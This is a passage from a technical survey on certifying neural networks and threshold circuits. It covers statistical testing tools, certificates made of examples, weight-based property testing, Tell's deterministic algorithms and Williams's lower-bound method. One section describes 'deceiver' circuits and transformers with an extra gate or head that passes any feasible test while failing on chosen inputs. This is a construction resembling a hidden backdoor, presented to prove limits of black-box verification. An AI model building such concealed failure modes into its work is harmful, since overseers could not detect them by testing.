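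For comparison, Baluta and colleagues ran ERAN, a white-box tool that propagates ranges through the network. ERAN timed out on all five large networks. On the digit networks, it was inconclusive for more than half of the pictures when the permitted change per pixel exceeded 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1). PROVERO gave an answer in over 95% of the cases that ERAN did not resolve, but its "yes" is a weaker guarantee because it allows a few altered versions to fail, whereas ERAN's allows none.

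A "yes" only supports the claim that the failure fraction is at most the limit plus the margin. Some digit runs used a limit of 0.0001 and a margin of 0.001, so the bound was 0.0011. Those runs took 80,424 samples on average, which Baluta and colleagues report as 687 times fewer than the estimation method. The estimation method is a weak baseline because it makes no use of how low the limit is. A fixed test with 10,600 samples that tolerates up to four failures would give the same two guarantees at 99% confidence, by an ordinary binomial calculation.

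The 99% confidence also applies to each verdict separately, so the guarantee would allow about 370 errors on average over 36,971 verdicts. Guaranteeing all the verdicts at once would require dividing δ by 36,971, which multiplies ln(1/δ) by only about 3.3.

A network that does well under random sampling is also often, but not reliably, harder to attack deliberately. For each picture, Baluta and colleagues found the largest alteration at which PROVERO still certified a low share of failures, and compared it with the smallest alteration at which a white-box attack succeeded. With 25 pictures per network, the average correlation was 0.86 for one standard attack and 0.84 for another. Correlations for individual networks ranged from 0.39 to 0.99.

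Because PROVERO needs only a network's outputs, it also works on networks that use randomness. Baluta and colleagues applied it to PixelDP, a classifier that adds noise internally and has its own robustness guarantee. For alterations up to five times as large as that guarantee covers, PROVERO returned "yes" for a limit of 1% with a further 1% margin.

*Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences (Technical Report)* (2025) extracts a small rule-based machine from a black-box network and uses random inputs to check how often the two agree. If they agree on a share p of ln(1/δ)/(2η²) samples, then with confidence 1 − δ they agree on at least p − η of all inputs. For 99% confidence and a margin of one percentage point, this takes about 23,000 samples, regardless of the network's size. According to the report, passing this check does not establish exact equivalence.

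*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead computes a guaranteed range for the probability that a network's output is safe. The method uses samples to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, divides the input space accordingly, and looks for regions that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The total probability of the safe regions is a lower limit on the probability that the output is safe, and one minus the total probability of the unsafe regions is an upper limit. The samples only guide the search, so the range doesn't depend on a confidence level.

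### Certificates made of examples

A list of test cases would give a stronger guarantee than a limit with a confidence level if any network that passed them all were correct on every input. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) study how long such a list has to be in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*. They assume that the tester knows a class that contains the network, such as threshold circuits with depth 2 and at most ten gates, but sees only the network's outputs.

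A set of labelled examples is a certificate for a target function if every function in the class that agrees with the target on those examples also agrees with it everywhere else. The certificate size is the number of examples in the smallest such set. The examples can be chosen deliberately, so the certificate size is the fewest that even an ideal examiner would need.

The number of examples needed depends heavily on the class of networks, even for majority on three bits. If the tester knows that the network is a single threshold gate, six examples are enough: the three inputs with exactly one 1 and the three with exactly two. A gate's weighted sum changes by the same amount whenever a given bit flips from 0 to 1, so a gate that is correct on these six inputs must also be correct on 000 and 111. All six are necessary. For example, the gate that fires when 2a + b + c ≥ 2 differs from majority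 only on 100, so it would pass any test that left out 100.

Now suppose the network may have a second gate. One gate can detect the input 111 and feed into the output gate with a weight of −2. The output gate then fires when

a + b + c − 2 × [1 if a + b + c ≥ 3, otherwise 0] ≥ 2.

This circuit computes three-bit majority correctly on every input except 111, and a similar circuit fails only on 000. The smallest certificate for majority now contains all eight inputs, which is the entire truth table.

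### One extra gate

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis generalise this with a disjoint-disagreement argument. Choose t of the n input bits and group the inputs into 2ᵗ blocks by the values of those bits. Suppose that for each block the class contains a "deceiver", a function that agrees with the target outside the block and disagrees with it somewhere inside. Each labelled example lies in only one block, so it can rule out at most one deceiver. A certificate must rule out all of them, so it needs at least 2ᵗ examples.

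For threshold circuits, one extra gate is enough to build every deceiver. Their theorem states that if a circuit of depth at most d (where d is at least 2) and at most s gates computes the target, then any certificate for the target against all circuits of depth at most d and at most s + 1 gates has at least 2ᵗ examples, for every t from 1 to n. The construction takes three steps:

1. Pick a block, meaning a pattern of t bits. The extra gate adds up the bits that should be 1, subtracts the bits that should be 0, and fires when the result reaches the number of 1s in the pattern. This happens only when all t bits match.
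2. Connect the extra gate to the output gate with a weight larger than everything else the output gate could add up. A positive weight forces the output to 1 whenever the pattern appears, and a negative weight forces it to 0.
3. Choose whichever of these two outputs is wrong on at least half of the block. Outside the block the extra gate stays at 0, so the circuit behaves exactly as before.

The extra gate reads the inputs directly, so the depth doesn't increase. When t = n, each block is a single input and the bound becomes 2ⁿ, so the only certificate is the complete truth table.

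This holds for every target, including those that are easy to certify in the smaller class. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove by a halving argument that such targets exist. As long as two of the remaining functions disagree on some input, the examiner adds that input with the label that leaves fewer functions. If the class has N functions, only one remains after at most log₂ N inputs, and for polynomially many threshold gates log₂ N is polynomial in n.

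In their explicit example, the function outputs 1 when exactly one input bit is 1 or all of them are, which takes two threshold gates to compute. Among circuits with at most two gates and depth 2, its smallest certificate has n(n − 1)/2 + 2n + 2 examples, or 5,152 for 100-bit inputs. If the tester has to allow for a third gate, that number rises to 2¹⁰⁰.

Other types of circuits must be slightly larger. If gates compute only AND and OR of any number of signals, two extra gates and one extra layer give the same bound. If each gate takes at most two signals, detecting a pattern of t bits requires a number of gates proportional to t, so the bound grows with the number of extra gates.

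Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove a similar theorem for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer carries a list of numbers for each position in its input, and its attention heads move information between positions. Their theorem covers transformers in which numbers have finite precision and each head averages the values at its highest-scoring positions. The enlarged transformer has one more head in its last layer and six more numbers per position.

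Four of the new numbers record whether a position matches the chosen pattern, contradicts it or isn't part of it. The new head gives a score of 2 to contradictions, 1 to matches and 0 to all other positions. If there are any contradictions, the head therefore reads only those and returns 0. Otherwise it reads only matches and returns 1. The last two numbers carry this result to the output, where it can override the original answer. For every function that the original architecture can compute, a certificate against the enlarged architecture then needs at least 2ᵗ examples. Deployed transformers generally use a smoother form of attention, which the theorem doesn't cover.

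### Allowing some failures

The effect of a tolerance on certificate length depends on whether it limits the number of failures or the fraction of inputs that fail. A deceiver with a pattern of t bits can be wrong on at least half of its block, or 2ⁿ⁻ᵗ⁻¹ inputs, which is a fraction 2⁻ᵗ⁻¹ of all inputs. If that number or fraction exceeds the corresponding tolerance, the examples still have to rule out all 2ᵗ deceivers.

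With 100-bit inputs and a tolerance of one million failures, we can take t = 79, so a certificate needs at least 2⁷⁹, or about 6 × 10²³, examples. In general, a tolerance of R failures requires roughly 2ⁿ/R examples, which is exponential in n whenever R is polynomial in n. If the tolerance is instead a failure fraction ε of one in a million, the same argument works only up to t = 18 and gives a lower bound of 262,144 examples. This bound is roughly 1/ε and doesn't grow with the length of the input.

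### Errors in trained addition models

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis illustrate these results with binary addition. The input consists of two n-bit numbers a and b and a proposed sum z, and the network should accept exactly when z = a + b. Two threshold gates can do this for any n. Adding a third gate that detects one particular value of a can make the circuit accept every proposed sum for that value. There is one such faulty circuit for each of the 2ⁿ values of a. Each fails on a fraction of about 2⁻ⁿ of inputs, and no two fail on the same input, so any m examples leave at least 2ⁿ − m of them undetected. Catching a given faulty circuit with 95% probability takes about 3,100 random tests for 10-bit numbers and about 5.5 × 10¹⁹ for 64-bit numbers.

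Since these circuits are hand-built, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis ran a second experiment to look for errors in trained models. They trained small transformers with about 205,000 parameters and held back a quarter of all pairs (a, b) for testing. For each pair, the data contained the correct sum and every version of it with one bit flipped. During training, the models also had to predict the carries and other intermediate results, which was meant to make them particularly strong.

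A model counted as finished when it made no errors on two fixed sets of examples, one from the training data and one from separate validation data. For 10-bit numbers, each set contained 20,000 pairs, or 240,000 examples. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis then tested 150 finished models for each number length on every held-out example.

| Length of a and b | Held-out examples | Models with errors, out of 150 | Errors per faulty model | Fewest examples that expose all faulty models |
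|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 163,840 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 bits | 3,145,728 | 10 | 1 to 29 (median 5) | 10 |
| 12 bits | 58,720,256 | 44 | 1 to 292 (median 15.5) | 40 |

The ten faulty 10-bit models shared no errors on the held-out set. Catching all ten with 95% probability would take a random sample of 3,010,601 examples, almost 96% of the set, mainly because at least one model made only one error. Someone who already knew where the errors were could catch all ten models with ten examples. The paper also describes a looser acceptance rule of 99.9% accuracy on the checks, under which 63 of 150 10-bit models had held-out errors.

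Of the 72 examples in the 10-bit test set on which any model failed, 65 were correct sums or sums with a flip in one of the top three bits, though these make up only a third of the set. Testing only these examples is more efficient, but some models failed on exactly one of them, so a random sample would have to cover 95% of them to catch each such model with 95% probability. One of the 12-bit models made no errors on examples of these kinds.

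These results show that ordinary training can leave rare errors that differ from one model to the next, even without an adversary. They concern particular models on a finite test set, and as Back de Luca and Fountoulakis point out, they don't establish that certificates for trained models must grow exponentially.

### Why the two results agree

If a model makes no errors on 240,000 examples, the zero-failure rule puts its failure fraction below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence. The rule holds only roughly here, because the examples came in groups of twelve and training continued until a model passed. The worst 10-bit model failed on 29 of 3,145,728 held-out examples, or about 9 × 10⁻⁶. That is within the limit, but the model still hadn't learned to recognise addition exactly.

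Random sampling can bound the fraction of inputs on which a single network fails, with a small chance that the bound is wrong. A certificate made of examples has to rule out, with certainty, every wrong function in a class, including functions that are right on exactly the listed examples. A deceiver that fails on one 100-bit input will pass any feasible number of random tests, but it still satisfies the claim "at most one failure in a million". A deceiver that is wrong on half of the inputs that share three fixed bits fails on one input in 16, and 47 random tests will catch it with 95% probability.

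The zero-failure rule does not depend on the network's size because the tester draws new inputs after training has finished. A list fixed before training must work for every network in the class. If the class contains H functions, slightly more than ln(H)/ε examples are enough for some list to exclude every function with a failure fraction above ε. This follows from adding up the chances that each such function passes every test on a randomly drawn list.

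A network with a billion 16-bit weights can compute at most 2^(16 billion) different functions. For a failure limit of one in 1,000, this gives a bound of about 1.1 × 10¹³ examples for a fixed list, whereas testing one finished network takes about 3,000 new random tests. That bound is still far from exponential in the number of input bits, so it is consistent with the lower bounds for a fixed failure fraction. A public benchmark is closer to a fixed list than to new random tests, because developers can keep adjusting a network until it passes.

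The lower bounds, like Agarwal's statistical barrier, also assume a black-box tester. Someone who could read the weights of a hand-built deceiver would find an extra gate connected to the output by an unusually large weight, though an adversary could presumably disguise it. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether testers who can choose their queries adaptively or inspect intermediate results could rule out deceivers efficiently.

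### Deciding from a few weights

*Property Testing of Computational Networks* (Czumaj and Sohler, 2025) studies what a tester can learn by reading a small number of weights instead of running the network. The basic network takes n bits, has one hidden layer of m ReLU units, and outputs 1 when its final weighted sum is positive. All weights are between −1 and 1. The main question is whether the network outputs 0 on every input. If an output of 1 signals a violation, this is the NP-hard question of whether the network ever fails.

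In property testing, the tester must usually accept a network that always outputs 0 and usually reject one that is far from doing so, but it may give either answer for networks in between. A network is far from always outputting 0 if changing a share α of the weights in each layer can't reduce the fraction of inputs with output 1 to β or less. Czumaj and Sohler's tester reads a number of weights proportional to ln²(1/(αλ))/α⁶, where λ is the permitted probability of error. This number doesn't depend on the size of the network, or on β as long as β is at least e^(−n/16).

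The tester picks a few input nodes and hidden units at random and reads the weights between them. It then adjusts the threshold at the output and checks whether this small network outputs 0 on all of its own inputs. If the full network is far from always outputting 0, some input produces a very large positive sum at the output, and the small network is likely to preserve enough of that sum for the tester to detect it.

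Reading a network's weights can detect problems that random inputs miss. Czumaj and Sohler construct networks that are far from always outputting 0, for a constant α and an exponentially small β, but that output 1 so rarely that a tester sampling random inputs would need exponentially many, on average, to find one that produces a 1. Their weight tester rejects these networks after reading a constant number of weights.

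However, acceptance only supports the claim that the network is not far from one that almost always outputs 0. It doesn't limit the fraction of inputs on which the tested network itself fails, because changing a small share of the weights can completely change what a network computes. Czumaj and Sohler prove that every sufficiently large network of this type is close either to one that always outputs 0 or to one that outputs 1 whenever any input bit is 1. A network that outputs 1 on half of its inputs can therefore be close to one that always outputs 0.

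The constants are also large. For α = 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, the expression for the number of weights is about 28 million before multiplying by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Czumaj and Sohler extend the method to several outputs and several hidden layers, but the number of weights then grows as a power of 1/α, with an exponent that increases with depth. Their simplified theorem for deeper networks also requires wide layers. With two hidden layers and α = 0.1, each layer would need more than ten billion nodes.

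The tester also relies on two concessions. First, it may occasionally reject a network that always outputs 0. Any tester that never does this must read a number of weights at least proportional to m. Second, β refers to the uniform distribution over inputs. Czumaj and Sohler prove that if the relevant distribution is unknown and the tester can only draw samples from it, the number of queries must grow at least as fast as n^(1−1/k) for every constant k greater than 1, which is almost proportional to the number of input bits.

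## Deterministic algorithms for threshold circuits with few exceptions

Random sampling always leaves some chance of error. A deterministic algorithm makes no random choices, so it gives the same answer every time. The best deterministic algorithms known for threshold circuits are fast only if the circuit has few wires and the user already knows that it either accepts almost every input or rejects almost every input.

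### Why avoid random samples

Someone who reads that a network passed three million tests has to trust that the tester drew the inputs at random and didn't select ones that pass. With a deterministic algorithm, the reader can repeat the calculation and get the same result. The practical gain is modest, since a few more samples make the chance of error in random testing negligible.

The main motivation is theoretical. Complexity theorists want to know whether every fast randomised algorithm has a deterministic counterpart of similar speed. For circuits, the standard task is to decide whether a circuit accepts at least two thirds of its inputs or at most one third, given that one is true. Testing the circuit on a hundred random inputs settles this with an error probability below 0.1%. *How to Find Water in the Ocean* (Tell, 2021), a survey of the field, reports that nobody had found a deterministic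 polynomial-time algorithm for this task, even for formulas made of "or" clauses joined by "and".

### Quantified derandomization

Goldreich and Wigderson (2016) proposed an easier task, called quantified derandomization, in *On Derandomizing Algorithms that Err Extremely Rarely*, the full version of a 2014 paper. The algorithm is given a circuit with n input bits that either accepts all but at most B(n) inputs or rejects all but at most B(n) inputs, and it has to decide which. (In their formal definition, which is one-sided, the circuit accepts all but B(n) inputs, and the algorithm has to find an input that the circuit accepts.) The assumption that one of the two cases holds is called the promise, and the inputs on which the circuit gives its rarer answer are the exceptions.

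If B is small, the task is easy to solve by running the circuit on any 2B + 1 different inputs and taking the majority answer, because at most B of them can be exceptions. The problem is interesting when B is far too large for this.

The promise can make the task much easier, as a warm-up example in Goldreich and Wigderson's paper shows. Suppose a formula has 1,000 clauses and is false on at most one assignment in 10,000. A clause with t literals is false on a fraction 2⁻ᵗ of assignments, so every clause must have at least 14 literals. An algorithm can, in polynomial time, list assignments so that each such clause is false on at most 2 in 10,000 of them. Summed over the 1,000 clauses, these failures cover at most 20% of the list, so at least 80% of it satisfies the formula. Without the promise, the formula could contain many three-literal clauses, each false on an eighth of all assignments,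 and the sum could exceed 100%, which would guarantee nothing about the list.

Goldreich and Wigderson solved the problem in polynomial time for constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates that have at most 2^(n^c) exceptions, for any constant c below 1.

### Tell's theorem

Tell's 2017 paper gave the first such algorithm for threshold circuits of every constant depth. For circuits with n input bits and depth d, the theorem requires that

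- the circuit has at most n^(1+2^(−10d)) wires, and
- it either accepts all but at most B(n) inputs or rejects all but at most B(n) inputs, where B(n) = 2^(n^(1−1/(5d))).

The algorithm then decides which case holds in time n^(O((log log n)²)), which is almost polynomial because the exponent grows very slowly with n. The gates can have arbitrary real weights.

At depth 2, the theorem allows 2^(n^0.9) exceptions. For a million input bits, this is about 2^251,189 of the 2^1,000,000 possible inputs, a fraction of about 2^(−748,811), which is far too small to measure by sampling. The circuit can have at most n^(1+1/1,048,576) wires, or about 13 more wires than input bits. These figures only indicate scale, because the theorem describes what happens as n grows.

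The same paper has a more general version in which circuits with more wires are allowed fewer exceptions. A depth-d circuit with n^(1+ε) wires may have up to 2^(n^(1−δ))/10 exceptions, where δ = d × 30^(d−1) × ε. At depth 2, δ is 60ε, so a circuit with 2^(n^0.9)/10 exceptions can have n^(1+1/600) wires, which is about 2.3% more wires than inputs when n is a million. Tell's survey quotes another setting, with n^(1+60^(−d)) wires and 2^(n^(1−1.61^(−d))) exceptions.

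### Fixing most of the inputs

The algorithm is white-box. It looks for a large set of inputs on which the circuit behaves like a single threshold gate. To get such a set, it fixes most of the input bits to constants and leaves the others free, which complexity theorists call a restriction.

If the algorithm leaves k bits free, the restricted circuit has 2ᵏ possible inputs. Even if all B exceptions are among them, they make up at most a tenth of these inputs when 2ᵏ is at least 10B. A circuit that accepts all but B inputs therefore accepts at least 90% of the restricted inputs, however the algorithm fixes the other bits. The algorithm then only needs to find which output the circuit gives on most of the restricted inputs.

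Chen, Santhanam and Srinivasan had designed a randomised procedure that simplifies threshold circuits with few wires by fixing randomly chosen input bits to random values. Tell replaced the random choices with the output of pseudorandom generators. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a long string, and it "fools" a gate if the gate accepts these long strings about as often as truly random ones. Tell's version of the procedure needs a seed of only O(log n × (log log n)²) bits, so the algorithm can remove the randomness by trying every seed.

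### One restriction step on a small circuit

Consider a circuit with eleven input bits, three gates in the first layer and an output gate:

- A fires when at least five of x₁, …, x₉ are 1;
- B fires when x₇ + x₁₀ ≥ 1;
- C fires when x₁₁ − x₈ ≥ 0;
- the output gate fires when at least two of A, B and C fire.

The algorithm first fixes the values of x₁ through x₆. If it picks them at random, the effect on A depends on how many of them are 1.

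| Number of 1s among x₁ to x₆ | Probability | How often A fires on the remaining inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 7/64 | never |
| 2 | 15/64 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 20/64 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 15/64 | 7/8 |
| 5 or 6 | 7/64 | always |

A is evenly balanced in only 20 of the 64 cases. Suppose that four of the bits are 1. A then fires unless x₇, x₈ and x₉ are all 0, so the algorithm replaces it with the constant 1. (If three of the bits had been 1, the algorithm would have had to fix x₇, x₈ and x₉ as well.)

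B and C read only two inputs each, so the algorithm simplifies them differently. It keeps x₇, x₈ and x₉ free, since no two of them feed B or C together, and fixes x₁₀ and x₁₁ to 0. B now equals x₇, and C is the negation of x₈. The output gate fires when 1 + x₇ + (1 − x₈) ≥ 2, which simplifies to

x₇ − x₈ ≥ 0.

The circuit now has depth 1 instead of 2. The new gate agrees with the original circuit on seven of the eight remaining inputs. They differ when x₇, x₈ and x₉ are all 0, because A is really 0 there and the original circuit outputs 0. This circuit is far too small to satisfy the promise, so it illustrates only how a layer is removed.

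### Why large gates become nearly constant

The effect is stronger in larger gates. Suppose a majority gate has 10,000 inputs, each counted as +1 or −1, and the restriction leaves 100 of them free. The sum of the 9,900 fixed inputs is typically about 100 in absolute value, and the sum of the free inputs about 10. About three quarters of the time, the fixed sum is more than 30 away from zero, and the free inputs then change the gate's answer at most about once in a thousand times.

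In general, suppose each input stays free with probability p. Tell shows that a majority gate stays undecided with probability at most about t√p, where "undecided" means that the fixed sum is within t typical deviations of the free sum. Otherwise, the probability that the free inputs change the answer shrinks exponentially in t².

A gate with unequal weights might depend mainly on its heavy inputs. If there are only a few, the restriction very probably fixes all of them, and the remaining weights behave much like those in a majority gate. If there are many levels of heavy inputs, the weights decrease exponentially, so the fixed sum rarely falls close enough to the threshold for the light inputs to matter.

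All of this depends only on the probability that a weighted sum of the fixed bits falls within a certain interval. One threshold gate can test whether the sum is below the interval, and another whether it is above. A generator that fools every threshold gate therefore gets the probability of falling inside the interval nearly right. Tell uses a generator by Gopalan, Kane and Meka to set the values of the fixed bits, and a simpler one to choose which bits stay free.

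### How the circuit loses a layer

For a circuit with n^(1+ε) wires, one round of the algorithm has four steps:

1. Fix every input that feeds more than 2n^ε gates. There are at most n/2 of these, because the circuit has so few wires.
2. Keep each remaining input free with probability p = n^(−11ε) and fix the rest. Most first-layer gates with more than n^(12ε) inputs become nearly constant, and the algorithm replaces them with constants.
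3. Fix all the free inputs that feed those large gates that are still undecided.
4. Choose a set of free inputs in which no two feed the same small gate, and fix all the others. Each small gate now depends on at most one input, so the algorithm replaces it with that input, its negation or a constant.

The third step requires the limit on wires. Undecided gates are rare enough that, with high probability, fewer wires lead into them than there are free inputs, and most of the free inputs stay free after the ones feeding these gates are fixed. If the circuit had many more wires than inputs, the undecided gates could depend on every free input, and fixing them all would leave none free.

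After one round, about n^(1−24ε) inputs are still free and the circuit has one fewer layer, but it has more wires relative to its free inputs. If n′ inputs are free, the limit on wires is now (n′)^(1+30ε), so the round has multiplied the ε in the exponent by 30. The algorithm needs d − 1 rounds to reduce the circuit to a single gate, which gives the factor of 30^(d−1) in the theorem.

The argument works only for extremely large n. With a million inputs and ε = 1/600, p is about 0.78, so most inputs would stay free and few gates would become nearly constant.

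### Why the bias survives later rounds

Replacing a gate with a constant causes errors on a few inputs, and later rounds could make these errors common. In the eleven-bit circuit, the algorithm replaced A with 1. If a later round fixed x₇, x₈ and x₉ to 0, A would be 0 on every remaining input and the replacement would always be wrong. In a large circuit, a replacement is wrong on only a tiny fraction of the current set, but those inputs can still outnumber all the inputs in the final set.

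This is unlikely with truly random values, because the share of errors stays the same on average over all ways of fixing the bits, so only a few ways can increase it greatly. Tell had to prove that the same holds for pseudorandom values.

Suppose a test takes the values of the fixed bits and checks whether the gate is still nearly constant on the remaining inputs. A generator that fooled this test would produce values as safe as random ones. It is unclear how to fool the test with a short seed, because the test may have to run the gate on every remaining input.

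Tell solves this with a simpler, randomised test that is used only in the proof and never run by the algorithm. The test picks a polynomial number of settings of the free bits at random and checks that the gate gives the expected constant on all of them. Each setting only shifts the gate's threshold, so the check for that setting is a threshold gate applied to the fixed bits. This check rarely fails when the fixed bits are random, so it also rarely fails when they come from the generator. Adding up these small failure probabilities shows that the whole test almost always passes, which would be very unlikely if the gate often gave a different output.

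For example, suppose a gate differs from a constant on at most an n^(−200) fraction of inputs. After a pseudorandom fixing, it differs from that constant on at most an n^(−10) fraction, except with probability n^(−10).

### The last gate

After d − 1 rounds, the algorithm has a single threshold gate that agrees with the circuit on at least nine tenths of the remaining inputs. It runs through all the seeds of the Gopalan–Kane–Meka generator to estimate how often this gate accepts, with an error of at most one fifth. It votes "accept" if the estimate is at least three fifths.

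| Share accepted | If the circuit accepts all but B inputs | If the circuit rejects all but B inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit on the remaining inputs | at least 9/10 | at most 1/10 |
| Last gate | at least 4/5 | at most 1/5 |
| Estimate | at least 3/5 | at most 2/5 |

The algorithm runs the procedure on every seed and accepts if most runs accept. A few seeds produce bad restrictions, and the runs on those seeds may give the wrong answer.

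### A separate generator for depth two

Tell's paper also gives a different method for depth-2 circuits, which allows many more wires but far fewer exceptions. For any constant ε > 0, it handles circuits with n^(3/2−ε) wires and at most 2^(n^(ε/2)) exceptions. The method is a pseudorandom generator that produces complete inputs for the circuit. A circuit that accepts all but the permitted number of inputs also accepts nearly all of the generator's outputs, and the same holds for rejection. The method is black-box because the generator's construction doesn't use the circuit's description.

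The generator keeps far fewer inputs free, roughly n^δ of them for some δ between ε/2 and 2ε/3. A gate with m inputs then depends on more than one free input with probability at most about m × p^(3/2), where p is n^(δ−1). Summed over the first layer, the expected number of such gates tends to zero. So in most cases every first-layer gate becomes a constant, a single input or its negation, and the circuit becomes exactly equal to one threshold gate.

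The limit on exceptions can be tiny for realistic n. With a million input variables and ε = 0.1, the circuit may have about 250 million wires, but the formula allows fewer than four exceptions. In that case, running the circuit on any seven different assignments and taking the majority would show which output it gives on almost all assignments.

### Polynomial threshold gates

*Satisfiability and Derandomization for Small Polynomial Threshold Circuits* (Kabanets and Lu, 2018) extended Tell's approach to gates that compare a polynomial, instead of a weighted sum, with a threshold. One such gate can compute functions that no single linear threshold gate can, such as "exactly one of x and y", which holds when x + y − 2xy ≥ 1.

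Their theorem covers circuits of depth d with at most n^(1+1/c^d) wires and at most 2^(n^(1−7/√c)) exceptions, where c is a constant of at least 122. The limit on exceptions in the abstract is larger, 2^(n^(1−1/c)). With c = 4,900, the theorem allows 2^(n^0.9) exceptions, as Tell's does at depth 2, but at that depth it allows only n^(1+1/24,010,000) wires.

If the polynomials have degree Δ, the running time is 2^((log n)^(O(Δ²))). For a fixed degree, this is quasi-polynomial, which is slower than Tell's algorithm but much faster than trying every input. Kabanets and Lu couldn't get an efficient algorithm just by swapping one generator for another, because known generators for polynomial threshold gates need long seeds when the error has to be small.

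### Circuits without a limit on depth

Tell's survey also covers general circuits, which have gates with at most two inputs and no limit on depth. No known deterministic algorithm for these is faster than running the circuit on 2B + 1 inputs, and finding one would essentially prove new circuit lower bounds.

However, a short list of test inputs does exist. For circuits with s gates and at most 2^((1−ε)n) exceptions, the survey proves that there is a single list, with length proportional to s × log(s)/n, on which every such circuit gives its majority answer for at least 99% of the entries. If s is proportional to n, the list has only about log n entries. The proof shows that a random list is so unlikely to fail for any particular circuit that some list must work for all of them.

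This is consistent with Back de Luca and Fountoulakis's theorem that a certificate made of examples can require the full truth table. Their certificate has to distinguish a perfect circuit from one that fails on a single input, while Tell's list only has to distinguish circuits that are nearly always right from circuits that are nearly always wrong.

The proof doesn't provide a fast way to find the list. Chen and Tell showed that one exists if there is a function whose whole truth table can be printed quickly but which much smaller circuits can't compute, even with a limited ability to guess. Under this assumption, which nobody has proved, a fast deterministic algorithm can write down n^δ test inputs that work for every linear-size circuit with at most 2^(n^(1−δ)) exceptions.

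### What a verdict proves

If a checking circuit satisfies the promise, an "accept" from Tell's algorithm proves that the network fails on at most B(n) inputs. But the algorithm doesn't check the promise. If the circuit accepts 90% of inputs, the theorem allows either answer.

The three-bit gate that was supposed to compute majority shows how this can go wrong. Its checking circuit is equivalent to the single gate b + c − a ≥ 0, which accepts seven eighths of inputs. For a single gate, Tell's algorithm skips to the final estimate, which is at least 7/8 − 1/5 = 0.675. This is above the cutoff of 0.6, so the algorithm accepts a network that fails on one input in eight.

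Without the promise, an answer of "accept" proves only that the circuit accepts more than B(n) inputs, because the theorem guarantees "reject" when the circuit accepts B(n) or fewer. At depth 2 with a million input bits, "accept" under the headline version of the theorem guarantees only that the network is right on more than a fraction 2^(−748,811) of inputs. An answer of "reject" proves that the network fails on more than B(n) inputs, which may still be a negligible share.

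Tell's theorem and PROVERO, the sampling tool, both allow either answer in a middle range. PROVERO's user can make that range narrow, but in Tell's theorem it covers almost everything between 0 and 100%.

Using the algorithm as a certificate requires first ruling out this middle range. This is possible for some specially constructed circuits, such as those that amplify a randomised algorithm's reliability until it almost never errs, but there is no known way to do it for trained networks in general. For instance, nothing indicated beforehand that the trained addition models would fail on a handful of held-out examples.

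Random sampling can't rule out the middle range either. Three million random tests without a failure are still consistent with any failure fraction from one in a million down to 2^(−748,811). A user who accepts a failure fraction of one in a million already has a certificate from the samples and doesn't need the algorithm. If the promise holds, testing a single random input gives the right answer except with probability B(n)/2ⁿ, so the algorithm's only advantage over that test is that it is deterministic.

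Averaging the results over all the restrictions could give a value far from the circuit's true acceptance probability, because Tell's generators fool single threshold gates, not whole circuits. Goldreich and Wigderson note the same limitation in their own method for AND/OR circuits, where the restrictions simplify the circuit but don't necessarily preserve the fraction of inputs it accepts.

A generator that fools the whole circuit would remove the need for a promise. Tell reports that Servedio and Tan built one for depth-2 threshold circuits with at most n^(2−ε) wires. One can estimate the acceptance probability of any such circuit to within 1/poly(n) by running through all the generator's seeds. This would certify a limit on the failure fraction, provided the limit is larger than the error. But the seed has n^(1−δ) bits for a small constant δ that depends on ε, so the calculation takes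 time 2^(n^(1−Ω(1))). That is faster than checking all 2ⁿ inputs but still infeasible for large n.

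## Why better algorithms would prove new circuit lower bounds

Tell's algorithm is reliable only for circuits that accept or reject almost everything. Without this promise, the problem is to deterministically estimate a circuit's acceptance probability to within a small additive error. An algorithm for this could certify networks directly. If it estimated a checking circuit's acceptance probability as 0.995, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.01, the network would fail on at most 1.5% of inputs.

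Random sampling solves this problem quickly, with a small chance of error. The obvious deterministic method runs the circuit on all 2ⁿ inputs, and Tell reported in 2021 that nobody knew a faster one for general circuits. Even a slightly faster deterministic algorithm would imply a circuit lower bound that theorists have sought for decades, which helps explain why progress has been slow.

### Functions that need large circuits

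Most functions need enormous circuits because there are far more functions than small circuits. A typical function of 100 bits needs about 10²⁸ two-input gates. It is much harder to prove that a particular computable function needs large circuits. Williams's *Algorithms for Circuits and Circuits for Algorithms* describes the conventional view that proving lower bounds is harder than designing algorithms. A designer only has to find one good method, but a lower bound has to rule out every small circuit, including those that work in bizarre ways.

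NEXP and E^NP are two very large classes of problems. NEXP contains the yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in exponential time (the proof may be exponentially long). E^NP contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in time 2^O(n) if it also gets instant answers to questions in NP. Theorists widely believe that both classes contain problems that no polynomial-size circuits can solve, but nobody has proved that either class contains a problem that even TC0 circuits can't solve.

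### Williams's algorithmic method

*Improving Exhaustive Search Implies Superpolynomial Lower Bounds* (Williams, 2010) shows that some problem in NEXP has no polynomial-size circuits if there is a fast enough algorithm for estimating a circuit's acceptance probability. It is enough for the algorithm to be accurate to within 1/6 on every polynomial-size circuit with n inputs and to run in time 2ⁿ/s(n), up to polynomial factors, where s grows faster than any polynomial.

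The speedup can be very small. If s(n) = n^(log n), then s(1,000) is about 10³⁰, so for a circuit with 1,000 inputs the number of steps falls from about 10³⁰¹ to about 10²⁷¹. Such an algorithm would be useless in practice, but it would still prove the lower bound.

The proof is by contradiction. Assume that every problem in NEXP has polynomial-size circuits, and take a problem whose "yes" answers have proofs about 2ⁿ bits long.

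1. Under the assumption, every "yes" has a proof that a small circuit can describe. Given a position, the circuit outputs the bit of the proof at that position.
2. An algorithm that is allowed to guess can guess this small circuit instead of the whole proof.
3. Checking the proof comes down to about 2ⁿ small tests, each of which involves only a few bits. A second small circuit takes the number of a test, gets the relevant bits from the guessed circuit, and outputs 1 if the test succeeds.
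4. The proof is valid if the second circuit accepts every input. A fast circuit-analysis algorithm can check this in fewer than 2ⁿ steps.

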